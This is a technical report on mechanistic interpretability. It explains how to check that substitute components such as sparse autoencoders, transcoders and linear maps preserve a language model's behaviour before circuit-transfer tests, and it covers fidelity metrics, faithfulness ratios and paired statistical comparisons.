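# Checking that a substitute component preserves a model's behaviour before testing whether a circuit transfers

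## What substitute components are, and why they complicate transfer tests

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain a trained neural network by the computations inside it. Much of this work is on language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as choosing "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, and looks for the parts of the network that produce it. Those parts and the connections between them form a circuit. The researcher may then ask whether the circuit transfers to other prompts, to a larger model, or to the same model after more training.

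The raw parts of a network are often hard to interpret, so researchers replace some of them with more readable approximations and study circuits in the altered network. The replacement can introduce errors, so researchers need to check how it changed the model's behaviour before they treat a transfer test as evidence about the circuit. There is no single accepted protocol for this check. Some of the steps are established practice, some are recent proposals, and some are only inferences from the two.

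### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Any vector that the network computes along the way is an activation. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which applies a nonlinear function to each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. With the indices for layer and token left out, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as

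$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Because each sublayer only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can remove or replace one contribution and still run the rest of the network. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

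Attention is comparatively easy to inspect because each head computes a visible pattern of which token draws on which. MLPs are harder to inspect. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) attributes this difficulty to neurons that each fire for several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers therefore use substitute components, which are approximations that stand in for one of a model's activations or modules. The original model is the network under study with all its own parts in place. The substituted model is the original model with one or more substitutes running inside it, which many papers call a "replacement model".

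### Four kinds of substitute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation out of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*,

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in activation space, called a feature. The number $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature fires, and is zero for most features on any given input; $b$ is a constant. The error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 entries for every dimension of the activation, and the error term still accounted for between 1 and 15% of the activation's variance. An experimenter can drop this term, which gives later layers an imperfect copy of the activation, or add it back, which gives them the exact original.

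A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \text{MLP}(x)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which features fire, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns the active features into an output vector. An SAE rewrites only a vector and leaves the MLP in place, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP. This gives researchers a readable connection between layers. Dunefsky and colleagues show that an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is the product of how strongly the earlier feature fires on the input and a fixed number that depends only on the transcoders' weights. Two SAE features separated by an MLP have no such fixed number, because the effect of one on the other changes with the input. However, the fixed number is a property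 of the transcoder. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, it is a property of the model only to the extent that the approximation is good. Replacing every MLP in a model is now ordinary practice. For example, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) does this with transcoders, holds attention fixed, and traces circuits for memory operations through the resulting model.

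In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, reconstruct the MLP output at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. The attraction is shorter chains. On a prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. The price is a causal structure that differs from the original's, and Ameisen and colleagues name this as a risk. When they put their largest cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token agreed with the original's on half of the test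 prompts. (They had kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easy cases were out.)

The simplest substitute is a fitted linear map, $f(x) = Wx + b$. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) recorded the inputs and outputs of an MLP on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted $W$ and $b$ by regularised least squares, and ran the model with the map in the MLP's place. The swap raised perplexity, a measure that rises as next-token predictions get worse, by 0.38% at layer 5 of GPT-2 Large and by 513% at layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B. Removing the nonlinearity barely affects predictions at most positions in a text but makes them much worse at a few, and Balogh could not predict which from the identity of the token. A behaviour that depends on those few positions could therefore fail even if the substitute barely changes average perplexity.

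### Circuits and how researchers score them

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the model's computation. The nodes are typically attention heads and MLPs, but in work with SAEs they can be single features. The edges represent the flow of information between nodes. Researchers who propose a circuit are claiming that this subset carries out the behaviour.

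Researchers test such claims by ablating or patching components. Ablating a component removes what it contributes on the particular input, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Patching a component replaces its activation with the value it takes on a different input. Marks and colleagues give an example with the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", where the measure $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A researcher runs the model on "The teacher" but sets one neuron to the value it had on "The teachers". If $m$ rises sharply, the neuron influences the model's choice of verb form. The change in $m$ is the neuron's indirect effect.

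To score a whole circuit, researchers ablate or patch everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Marks and colleagues use the ratio

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

and Mueller and colleagues adopt the same form. Here $m$ is a number that measures the behaviour, averaged over a dataset, and often it is the difference between two logits. $m(M)$ is its value for the full model $M$, and $m(C)$ its value when only the circuit $C$ is intact. $m(\varnothing)$ is the value for the empty circuit, after the researcher has ablated every component. It serves as a floor: under ablation to averages, it is what the model achieves with information about the task in general and none about the input. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing above the floor, and a score of 1 that it matches the full model. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 0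 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit under test, then $f$ is 0.75.

The ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies sentences whose opening words invite a wrong reading, reports a ratio of 0.20 for one sentence type and 3.48 for another. In the second case, the circuit on its own produced a far larger effect than the full model, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that counteract the behaviour.

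A score near 1 shows how much performance the circuit can support, but not how much the intact model depends on it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) observes that other components may compensate once the circuit is gone. Wiping out the circuit's surroundings also changes the conditions in which it runs. In controlled comparisons, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that, as a result, the circuit that reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well can get the better score of two equally sized circuits. These difficulties arise even when the model contains no substitute.

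### What transfers to what

Papers use "transfer" to mean several things. One is transfer across inputs or tasks, where the model stays the same and the data change. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes a circuit found on one variant of a prompt, such as one with people's names, and scores it on another variant, such as one with letters in place of the names. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) scores a circuit found on one task on a different task and calls the result cross-task faithfulness.

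In transfer across models or checkpoints (saved states of one model during training), the network itself changes. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) normally keeps the architecture the same, so each attention head has an obvious counterpart in the fine-tuned model. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) uses this pairing to compare circuits. Models of different sizes have no such pairing. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, the two smallest Llama-3 models have 528 and 700 nodes, so Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) learned a matrix $W$ that turns importance scores $s_S$ for the smaller model's nodes into predicted scores $\hat{s}_L = s_S W$ for the larger model's. They trained $W$ so that the predicted circuit restores the larger model's output. The result of their transfer test therefore depends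 on both the source circuit and $W$. In their hardest setting, they trained $W$ on some tasks and tested it on another, which combines a change of model with a change of task.

The remaining kind of transfer is from the substituted model back to the original. A circuit made of transcoder features is, strictly, a circuit of the substituted model. Ameisen and colleagues treat their circuits as hypotheses about the original model, and check them by perturbing the original and comparing the effects. Every study that uses a substitute to explain the original model relies on this kind of transfer, even if it isn't called that. A researcher who finds a circuit in a substituted model on one task and tries it on a second task is therefore using a single score to test both whether the circuit transfers between tasks and whether it transfers from the substituted model to the original.

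### One score, two readings

When a substitute is in place, something other than the circuit could explain either a positive result or a null result (no transfer, or none distinguishable from noise).

| Result of the transfer test | Reading if the substitute is sound | Rival reading if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Null | The circuit does not transfer. | The substitute destroyed the behaviour, and no circuit could have scored well. |
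| Positive | The circuit transfers. | The substitute supplies a route to the right output that the original does not use. |

Both rival readings are plausible. Marks and colleagues report that removing the error terms of their residual-stream SAEs severely disrupts the model and limits the performance any circuit can reach. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the false positive with a patch that changed a model's answer through a pathway that had been dormant until the intervention. The patched direction caused the false positive in that case, but a substitute component can cause the same problem.

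The faithfulness ratio can hide this ambiguity, depending on which model supplies $m(M)$. Suppose the original model scores 4 and the floor is 0 in both models. The substitute damages the behaviour, so the full substituted model scores only 1, and the transferred circuit scores 0.9 when run inside it. Then $f$ is 0.9 when measured against the substituted model, which looks like nearly perfect transfer, but 0.225 when measured against the original, which looks like failure. Neither figure separates the loss caused by the circuit from the loss caused by the substitute. If the substituted model scores close to the floor, the denominator of the first ratio is close to zero, and small random changes in the scores can change the ratio greatly. This is an inference from the formula, not a published finding, but it is reason enough to report the raw scores of both full models beside any ratio.

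### The word "faithfulness"

The literature uses "faithfulness" for at least three properties. One is how closely a substitute matches what it replaces. Dunefsky and colleagues use the word this way, defining "faithfulness loss" as the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. Ladner and Althoff likewise call a substitute faithful if its output stays within a small distance $\delta$ of the original's for every input in a set. They describe this as a match between computations, although the criterion compares only outputs.

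Applied to a circuit, the word means how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, but papers use different formulas to measure this. Mueller and colleagues complain that the measure is often defined ad hoc. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses a distance between circuit and model, where lower is better. The fine-tuning study uses a percentage, $1 - |F(M) - F(C)|/F(M)$, where $F$ is performance. If a circuit performs twice as well as the full model and the floor is zero, the ratio $f$ is 2 and the percentage is 0.

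A substitute can also be judged by whether it preserves the model's internal steps. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean that the substituted model and the original respond alike to perturbations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the same step-by-step account. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that a substitute can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds "attribution faithfulness", which concerns whether a method credits the right components.

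This report uses separate terms for these three properties. Fidelity is how closely the substituted model's activations or outputs match the original's. Circuit faithfulness refers only to the ratio $f$. Mechanistic agreement means that the substitute gives the same output as the original and produces it by the same internal steps.

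## Measuring general fidelity on ordinary inputs

The first check, made before looking at any particular behaviour, is to run the original and substituted models on the same passages of ordinary text and measure how far apart their activations or predictions are. Teams that release SAEs usually publish such figures, but there is less agreement about which to rely on. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*, noted that the field had no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality. They used the increase in the model's prediction loss as their primary measure and the error in the activations as their secondary one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used much the same pair for a suite of SAEs on the Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

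### The standard measures

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares activations. If $x$ is an activation in the original model, $\hat{x}$ the substitute's version of it and $\bar{x}$ the average activation over the dataset, then

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means the substitute is an exact copy. An FVU of 1 means it does no better than always outputting the average, and values above 1 mean it does worse. Some papers report the fraction of variance explained, which is $1-\text{FVU}$. FVU takes little compute because it doesn't require running the rest of the network, but this also means it doesn't measure how errors affect later layers. An error in a direction that later layers don't use counts as much as an equally large error in a direction they depend on.

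The increase in cross-entropy measures that downstream effect. Cross-entropy is the average, over all positions in a text, of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. The researcher splices the substitute into the model, runs it, and subtracts:

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\text{sub}} - \text{CE}_{\text{orig}}$$

Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so Balogh's perplexity rises of 0.38% and 513% correspond to increases of about 0.004 and 1.8 nats. $\Delta\text{CE}$ has the weakness of being a signed average, so where the substitute improves predictions at some positions and worsens them at others, the effects cancel.

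Loss recovered puts $\Delta\text{CE}$ on a scale that runs from complete ablation to a perfect substitute:

$$\text{Recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{sub}} - \text{CE}_{\text{orig}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \text{CE}_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $\text{CE}_{\text{abl}}$ is the loss after the researcher completely ablates the activation. Suppose the original model's loss is 3.0 and the substitute raises it to 3.3. If ablation raises the loss to 12.0, the score is $1 - 0.3/9.0$, or 97%. If ablation raises it only to 5.0, the same substitute scores $1 - 0.3/2.0$, or 85%.

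The baseline depends on the site and on whether the researcher ablates to zero or to the average. Lieberum and colleagues point out that ablating the residual stream hurts a model far more than ablating a single layer's output, so a substitute that adds the same loss scores higher in the residual stream. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) ablate to zero, and their published figures imply that this raises the loss by about six or seven nats. On that scale, an SAE that added 0.10 nats to the loss would score about 98%. A reader can interpret the percentage only if the paper also gives the raw losses.

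KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the two models' whole probability distributions over the next token. With $p$ for the original's probabilities and $q$ for the substituted model's,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the researcher averages the result over positions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so deviations at different positions cannot cancel.

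An invented example shows how KL divergence differs from $\Delta\text{CE}$. The vocabulary has two tokens, the text has two positions, and the original model gives each token a probability of 0.5 at both positions. The substituted model gives the correct token 0.8 at one position and 0.3125 at the other. Cross-entropy falls by 0.47 nats at the first and rises by 0.47 nats at the second, so $\Delta\text{CE}$ is zero, but the average KL divergence is 0.15 nats.

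$\Delta\text{CE}$ and KL divergence both average $\ln p(v) - \ln q(v)$, but $\Delta\text{CE}$ uses only the token that came next in the text, while KL divergence averages over all tokens, weighted by the original model's probabilities. If the original model had generated the text by sampling from its predictions, the two would be equal in expectation. But people wrote most test text, so $\Delta\text{CE}$ can be zero or negative while the KL divergence is large.

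KL divergence can also miss important changes, because it gives little weight to tokens that are improbable under the original model. A substitute that raises one token's probability a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, adds only about 0.01 nats if it scales the other probabilities down evenly. This would matter if the behaviour under study involved a token that the original model almost never predicts.

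Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_v p_t(v) = \arg\max_v q_t(v)\big]$$

Top-1 agreement is easy to understand, but it only measures whether both models rank the same token first. The original model's top token can fall from a probability of 0.9 to 0.4 without changing the score, while a tiny error can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. The score therefore depends heavily on how many near ties the test text contains. The 50% agreement that Ameisen and colleagues reported, for instance, would presumably have been higher on unfiltered text. Papers also use "top-1 accuracy" for agreement with the token that actually follows in the text, which is a different quantity.

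### Where the measures disagree

The choice between these measures matters because they can rank substitutes differently. In Gemma Scope, FVU was roughly the same for SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but the loss increase was consistently higher for the residual-stream SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because all earlier layers communicate with later ones through the residual stream. A single layer's output is only a small part of that stream, so even a large error in it is a small error in the later layers' input.

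He and colleagues found a different order in Qwen3-1.7B, where the SAEs on attention outputs restored the model's performance least well. The two teams recorded attention outputs at different points, before and after the layer's final linear map, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they make it unsafe to assume that a ranking of sites from one model holds in another. When He and colleagues raised the number of features that could be active at once from 80 to 160, the variance explained changed little, but the loss-based measure generally improved.

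The measures also diverge when SAEs are used on a fine-tuned version of the model they were trained on. Lieberum and colleagues took SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and spliced them into the version fine-tuned for chat. The loss rose almost as little as with SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but the base SAEs compared less favourably on FVU. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning adds some chat-specific features that the base SAEs miss and that have little effect on next-token prediction. The test text was sampled from the chat model, so by the relation above the loss increase also estimates the KL divergence. Cancellation between positions is therefore unlikely to explain why the two measures differ.

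Closeness in the weights is also a poor guide to whether a substitute preserves behaviour. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. They fitted one version to the weights alone and another to the model's activations on real text. At their 75% sparsity setting, the version fitted to the weights was closer to $W$, with a relative error of 0.366 against 0.415, but the version fitted to activations gave the lower prediction loss because it used its limited number of nonzero entries for directions that occur in real activations.

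Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a sharper disagreement between FVU and KL divergence when they compared transcoders with a much cruder substitute. They kept only the most active neurons of each MLP (about 50 per token) and set the rest to zero. This alone was a bad substitute, with an FVU above 1 and a high KL divergence on Gemma 3 4B. They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned MLP's output. The corrected neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a substantially higher FVU. This pattern held across several models, so a researcher who looked only at FVU would have chosen the transcoder despite its higher KL divergence.

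Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. Some of their evidence supports this. When they added a further term that reads the MLP's input directly, FVU dropped below the transcoders' level but KL divergence did not improve. However, they trained the corrections on a loss that included KL divergence from the original model, whereas transcoder training normally targets the MLP's output. Some of the neurons' advantage on KL may therefore come from that training. Giving the transcoders the same short fine-tuning would separate the two explanations. On the Replacement Score, a measure that Ameisen and colleagues devised for circuit graphs, one family of transcoders scored better than the neurons at practical levels of sparsity.

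### When the substitute predicts better than the original

Since $\Delta\text{CE}$ is signed, a substitute can score better than the original model. Zeng and colleagues report such a case with their ScopeSAE. For each token, ScopeSAE uses gradients to estimate which layer's activation most influences the next-token prediction, then reconstructs that activation and writes the reconstruction back at the same layer. The paper compares it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a conventional SAE at a fixed layer (TopK) and with RouteSAE, which learns to choose a layer. All three had 64 active features.

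| Measure | ScopeSAE | TopK | RouteSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in cross-entropy (nats) | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| KL divergence from the original | 495 | 109 | 83 |
| Normalised squared error of activations | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

ScopeSAE comes first on cross-entropy and last on the other two measures. The KL figures look too large to be per-token values. Zeng and colleagues computed the divergence during training with a setting that can sum it over a whole passage. If the table's values are sums over 512-token passages, the divergence is about 0.97 nats per token for ScopeSAE and about 0.21 for TopK.

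The method uses the true next token to choose the layer, which could give it an unfair advantage. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with the model's own top prediction in place of the true token, and the loss still fell by about 0.2 nats. They think the loss falls because the SAE discards parts of the activation that do not help the prediction. When they added back the part of the discarded activation orthogonal to the prediction gradient, the loss rose by 0.33 nats. They attribute the high KL divergence to sharper predictions rather than a bad reconstruction.

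That may explain why the loss fell, but it does not make the substitute faithful. Fidelity means closeness to the original, and a model that predicts text better than the original is a different model. The best evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues' follow-up, which fine-tuned the SAE's decoder to bring the output distribution closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, and the loss went from 0.20 nats below the original's to 0.07 above it. So the improvement disappeared as the substituted model became more like the original. For someone who wants to explain the original model, a negative $\Delta\text{CE}$ is an error, even though it means a lower loss. It could produce a false positive in a transfer test if the circuit succeeds on inputs where the original model fails. The sensible target for $\Delta\text{CE}$ is therefore zero, with KL divergence reported beside it.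 This is an inference from the definitions and from Zeng and colleagues' results, and no published standard requires it.

### The choice of test text

All these measures are averages over some body of text, so the choice of text can change the result. Lieberum and colleagues measured the loss increase separately on several parts of The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Their SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on the multilingual Europarl, probably because they had trained the SAEs on mostly English text.

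Yu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, show that the ranking of two substitutes can reverse as well. Their aim was to make models cheaper to run, but the substitute they tested is a fitted linear map of the kind that interpretability researchers use. They removed two consecutive layers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and put in their place

$$g(h) = h + Wh + b$$

where $h$ is the token's vector in the residual stream. They kept the rest of the model frozen and fitted $W$ and $b$ in several ways. The main comparison was between two of them. One minimised the squared distance between $g(h)$ and the vector that the skipped layers would have produced. The other ignored that vector and minimised the next-token loss of the whole model. Both used the same optimiser, the same 256 updates and the same passages from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Yu and colleagues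 repeated this at three depths in the network and with three orderings of the training data, which gave nine pairs.

On unseen WikiText-2 articles, substitutes trained on next-token loss had lower loss in all nine comparisons, by an average of 0.1901 nats per token (95% interval 0.1826 to 0.1976), even though their reconstruction error and KL divergence from the original were both larger. On LAMBADA, a set of passages taken from novels for a word-prediction test, their loss was higher in all nine comparisons, by 0.160, 0.195 and 0.070 nats at the three depths. At every depth, they did worse on average than deleting the two layers without replacing them.

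The narrow interval reflects only variation in the order of the training data. All nine pairs come from one pretrained model and 21 training articles, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. An earlier experiment on GPT-2 small also supports the direction of the effect. Yu and colleagues compared training on next-token loss with a least-squares fit to the skipped layers' output. Training on next-token loss gave the lower loss on WikiText-2 at all five places they tested, while the least-squares fit gave the lower loss on LAMBADA at all five. They had also predicted that KL divergence and loss would rise together across their fits, but on WikiText-2 the correlation was negative at every place, between −0.19 and −0.88.

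At two of the three depths in Qwen3, the substituted model had a lower loss on WikiText-2 than the original, much as with ScopeSAE, but every substitute did worse than the original on LAMBADA. The most likely explanation is that training on next-token loss taught the map to predict Wikipedia text. Yu and colleagues did not give the original model the same extra training, so their results don't show how much of the WikiText-2 gain it would have shared. Circuit studies should measure fidelity on at least one kind of text absent from the substitute's training data, because the prompts in a transfer test are rarely typical training text.

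Yu and colleagues also propose a protocol of four rules for judging a substitute:

- Fix the point at which the substitute hands over to the rest of the model, keep everything after that point unchanged, and assess the substitute again whenever the rest of the model or the test text changes.
- Train the same shortened network from scratch as a control.
- If the original's own layers also receive training, compare the substitute both with those layers and with a copy that had the same training and no substitute.
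- Count the full running cost, and let any mechanism that chooses between paths use only information available when the model is in use.

This is a recent proposal for model compression, and nobody has yet adopted it as a standard for interpretability. Its rules on handover and extra training apply directly to interpretability. The cost rule matters less there, but ScopeSAE breaks the rule's condition on information when it selects layers using the true next token.

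The first rule also covers models in which later parts make a choice, such as which of several expert modules to run. A substitute can then do harm in two ways, which Yu and colleagues separate with an exact identity. Let $\ell_F(a)$ and $\ell_M(a)$ be the loss after the original layers and after the substitute when the model goes on to make choice $a$, and let $a_F$ and $a_M$ be the choices that it actually makes in the two cases:

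$$\ell_M(a_M) - \ell_F(a_F) = \big[\ell_M(a_F) - \ell_F(a_F)\big] + \big[\ell_M(a_M) - \ell_M(a_F)\big]$$

The first bracket is the damage with the choice of experts held fixed, and the second is the effect of changing that choice. In a small network with eight experts, the changed choice raised the loss on one family of synthetic tasks and lowered it on another. The total can therefore be small even when the substituted model sends its inputs to different experts.

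### Matching fidelity before comparing circuits

General fidelity matters most when a researcher compares circuits from two different substitutes. Yan and colleagues tested whether their sparse factors give smaller circuits than transcoders do. They score each circuit by its task performance as a fraction of what the same method's substituted model achieves before pruning. If one substitute has lost half of the behaviour, its circuit has to account for only the remaining half. A small circuit could then mean either that the method finds compact mechanisms or that the substitute preserved less of the behaviour.

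Yan and colleagues therefore compare circuits only between substitutes whose cross-entropy differs by at most 0.001 nats before pruning. VPD, one of the competing methods, splits a model's weights into components and learns which of them to use on each input. Its original form, which trains on KL divergence, could not meet this condition because its loss levelled off too high to match the others. Yan and colleagues kept it in their fidelity results but replaced it in the circuit comparison with a variant trained on local reconstruction. That was the right decision, although it means that their circuit results do not test the original form of VPD.

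One of their settings illustrates the risk. A sparser version of their factors had a somewhat higher loss than the version in the matched comparison, but it needed fewer connections to retain the same share of the task performance. In an unmatched comparison, the less faithful version would have looked like the better tool. But part of its advantage arises because sparser factors have fewer connections to count, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of lower fidelity.

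Matching average loss is still a weak test. Two substitutes can have equal cross-entropy and very different KL divergence, so it would be safer to match both. Even with equal loss on ordinary text, two models can differ in ability on a task. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices of GPT-2 small and compared the result with a model trained from the start with sparse weights. The losses were 3.44 and 3.45. Ablating the circuits hurt the modified GPT-2 on all four test tasks, but in the sparse-trained model it made almost no difference, or even helped, on two of them: completing a function's documentation, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The sparse-trained model may never have learned those two tasks well, and average loss on web text would hardly reveal that.

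## Checking the behaviour under study, with and without error terms

Average loss can hide damage to a single behaviour, so the next check uses the task itself. The researcher runs the original and substituted models on the prompts from the planned transfer test, scores both with that test's metric, and compares the two scores for each prompt.

Anders and Bloom (2024), cited in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), ran a model on language benchmarks with SAE reconstructions in place of its own activations. The full procedure below combines tests of this kind with ordinary statistical practice for paired measurements, but it is not a published standard.

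### How a behaviour can fail while average loss holds

In an invented example, the behaviour is subject-verb agreement, and the metric is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. The original model scores 3.0 on average and the substituted model 0.9. If the two verb forms are the only plausible continuations, this drop lowers the probability of the correct form from 95% to 71% and raises the cross-entropy at that position by 0.29 nats. If one position in 500 of ordinary text requires this choice, and the loss is unchanged elsewhere, the average loss rises by about 0.0006 nats. That is less than the 0.001 nats by which Yan and colleagues let substitutes differ when matching them for fidelity.

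Accuracy might not reveal the damage either. A logit difference of 0.9 still favours the correct verb, so the model could choose the right form on most prompts even after losing 70% of its margin.

The average of 0.9 could also result from different kinds of damage, which only the individual scores can distinguish. Every prompt's score might have dropped to about 0.9, leaving the behaviour weak but present throughout. Or 30% of the prompts might have kept their score of 3.0 while the rest fell to zero, in which case a circuit tested in this model would seem to work on some prompts and fail on others. The substituted model might also have become biased towards singular verbs, scoring 3.9 on prompts with singular subjects and −2.1 on prompts with plural ones.

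### The paired comparison

The check has five steps:

1. Fix the prompts and the metric before running the substituted model, and use prompts that played no part in finding the circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, extracted circuits from 1,000 examples of each task and measured accuracy on 200 others.
2. Confirm that the original model can do the task. When Li and Subramani examined saved states from the training of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, its accuracy was around chance for most of training, and they found the effect of ablating circuits hard to interpret.
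3. Run the original model and record its score $m_{\text{orig}}(x_i)$ on each prompt $x_i$.
4. Put substitutes in the places where the transfer test will have them, leave the error terms out, and record $m_{\text{sub}}(x_i)$.
5. Compute $d_i = m_{\text{sub}}(x_i) - m_{\text{orig}}(x_i)$ for each prompt. Report both averages, the average and spread of $d_i$, and the number of prompts on which the model's answer changed in each direction.

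Pairing makes the comparison much more sensitive, because some prompts are harder than others for both models. With $n$ prompts, standard deviations $s_o$ and $s_s$ for the two sets of scores, and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_o^2 + s_s^2 - 2\rho\, s_o s_s}{n}}$$

If both standard deviations are 2, the correlation is 0.95 and there are 100 prompts, the standard error of the mean paired difference is 0.06. Ignoring the pairing would give 0.28. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. A hundred sentences from one template that differ only in their nouns contain less information than a hundred unrelated sentences, so the true uncertainty is larger.

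Step 5 counts changes in both directions because a prompt that only the substituted model answers correctly could produce a false positive. Researchers often keep only the prompts that the original model answers correctly, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they measured agreement on the next token. That is sensible for measuring what the substitution loses, but it removes every prompt on which the substituted model could improve on the original.

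Running a second, unrelated task also helps. Li and Subramani found circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, and the circuits for different tasks shared most of their components, mainly MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks were about 4% of the model's components but up to 41% of a circuit. Because transcoders replace MLP blocks, one that harms the task under study may also harm many others. A researcher who tests only one task could mistake this general damage for an effect specific to that behaviour.

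### Matching the sites, positions and number of substitutions

Step 4 requires the same conditions as the transfer test because a substitute that works alone can fail in company. Let $h_\ell$ be the activation that enters layer $\ell$ in the original model and $\tilde{h}_\ell$ the activation that enters it in the substituted model. Let $F_\ell$ be the original layer and $G_\ell$ the same layer with its substitute. The error after the layer is then

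$$\tilde{h}_{\ell+1} - h_{\ell+1} = \big[G_\ell(\tilde{h}_\ell) - F_\ell(\tilde{h}_\ell)\big] + \big[F_\ell(\tilde{h}_\ell) - F_\ell(h_\ell)\big]$$

The first bracket is the new error that this substitute adds. The second is the error from earlier layers after the original layer has acted on it. The residual stream carries earlier errors forward by default, and a layer can shrink or amplify them. When a researcher tests one substitute at a time, the incoming activation is the original one, so the second bracket is zero and the first takes its most favourable value. When many substitutes are used together, each receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Ameisen and colleagues note this for their cross-layer transcoders, which they trained only on activations from the original model.

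The errors add up faster when they point in similar directions. Suppose 16 substitutes each add an error 5% as long as the activation, and the layers pass errors on unchanged. The total error is about 20% of the activation's length if the errors point in unrelated directions, and 80% if they all point the same way. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the original model's activations, which seems small given that the substituted model agreed with the original on the next token 50% of the time.

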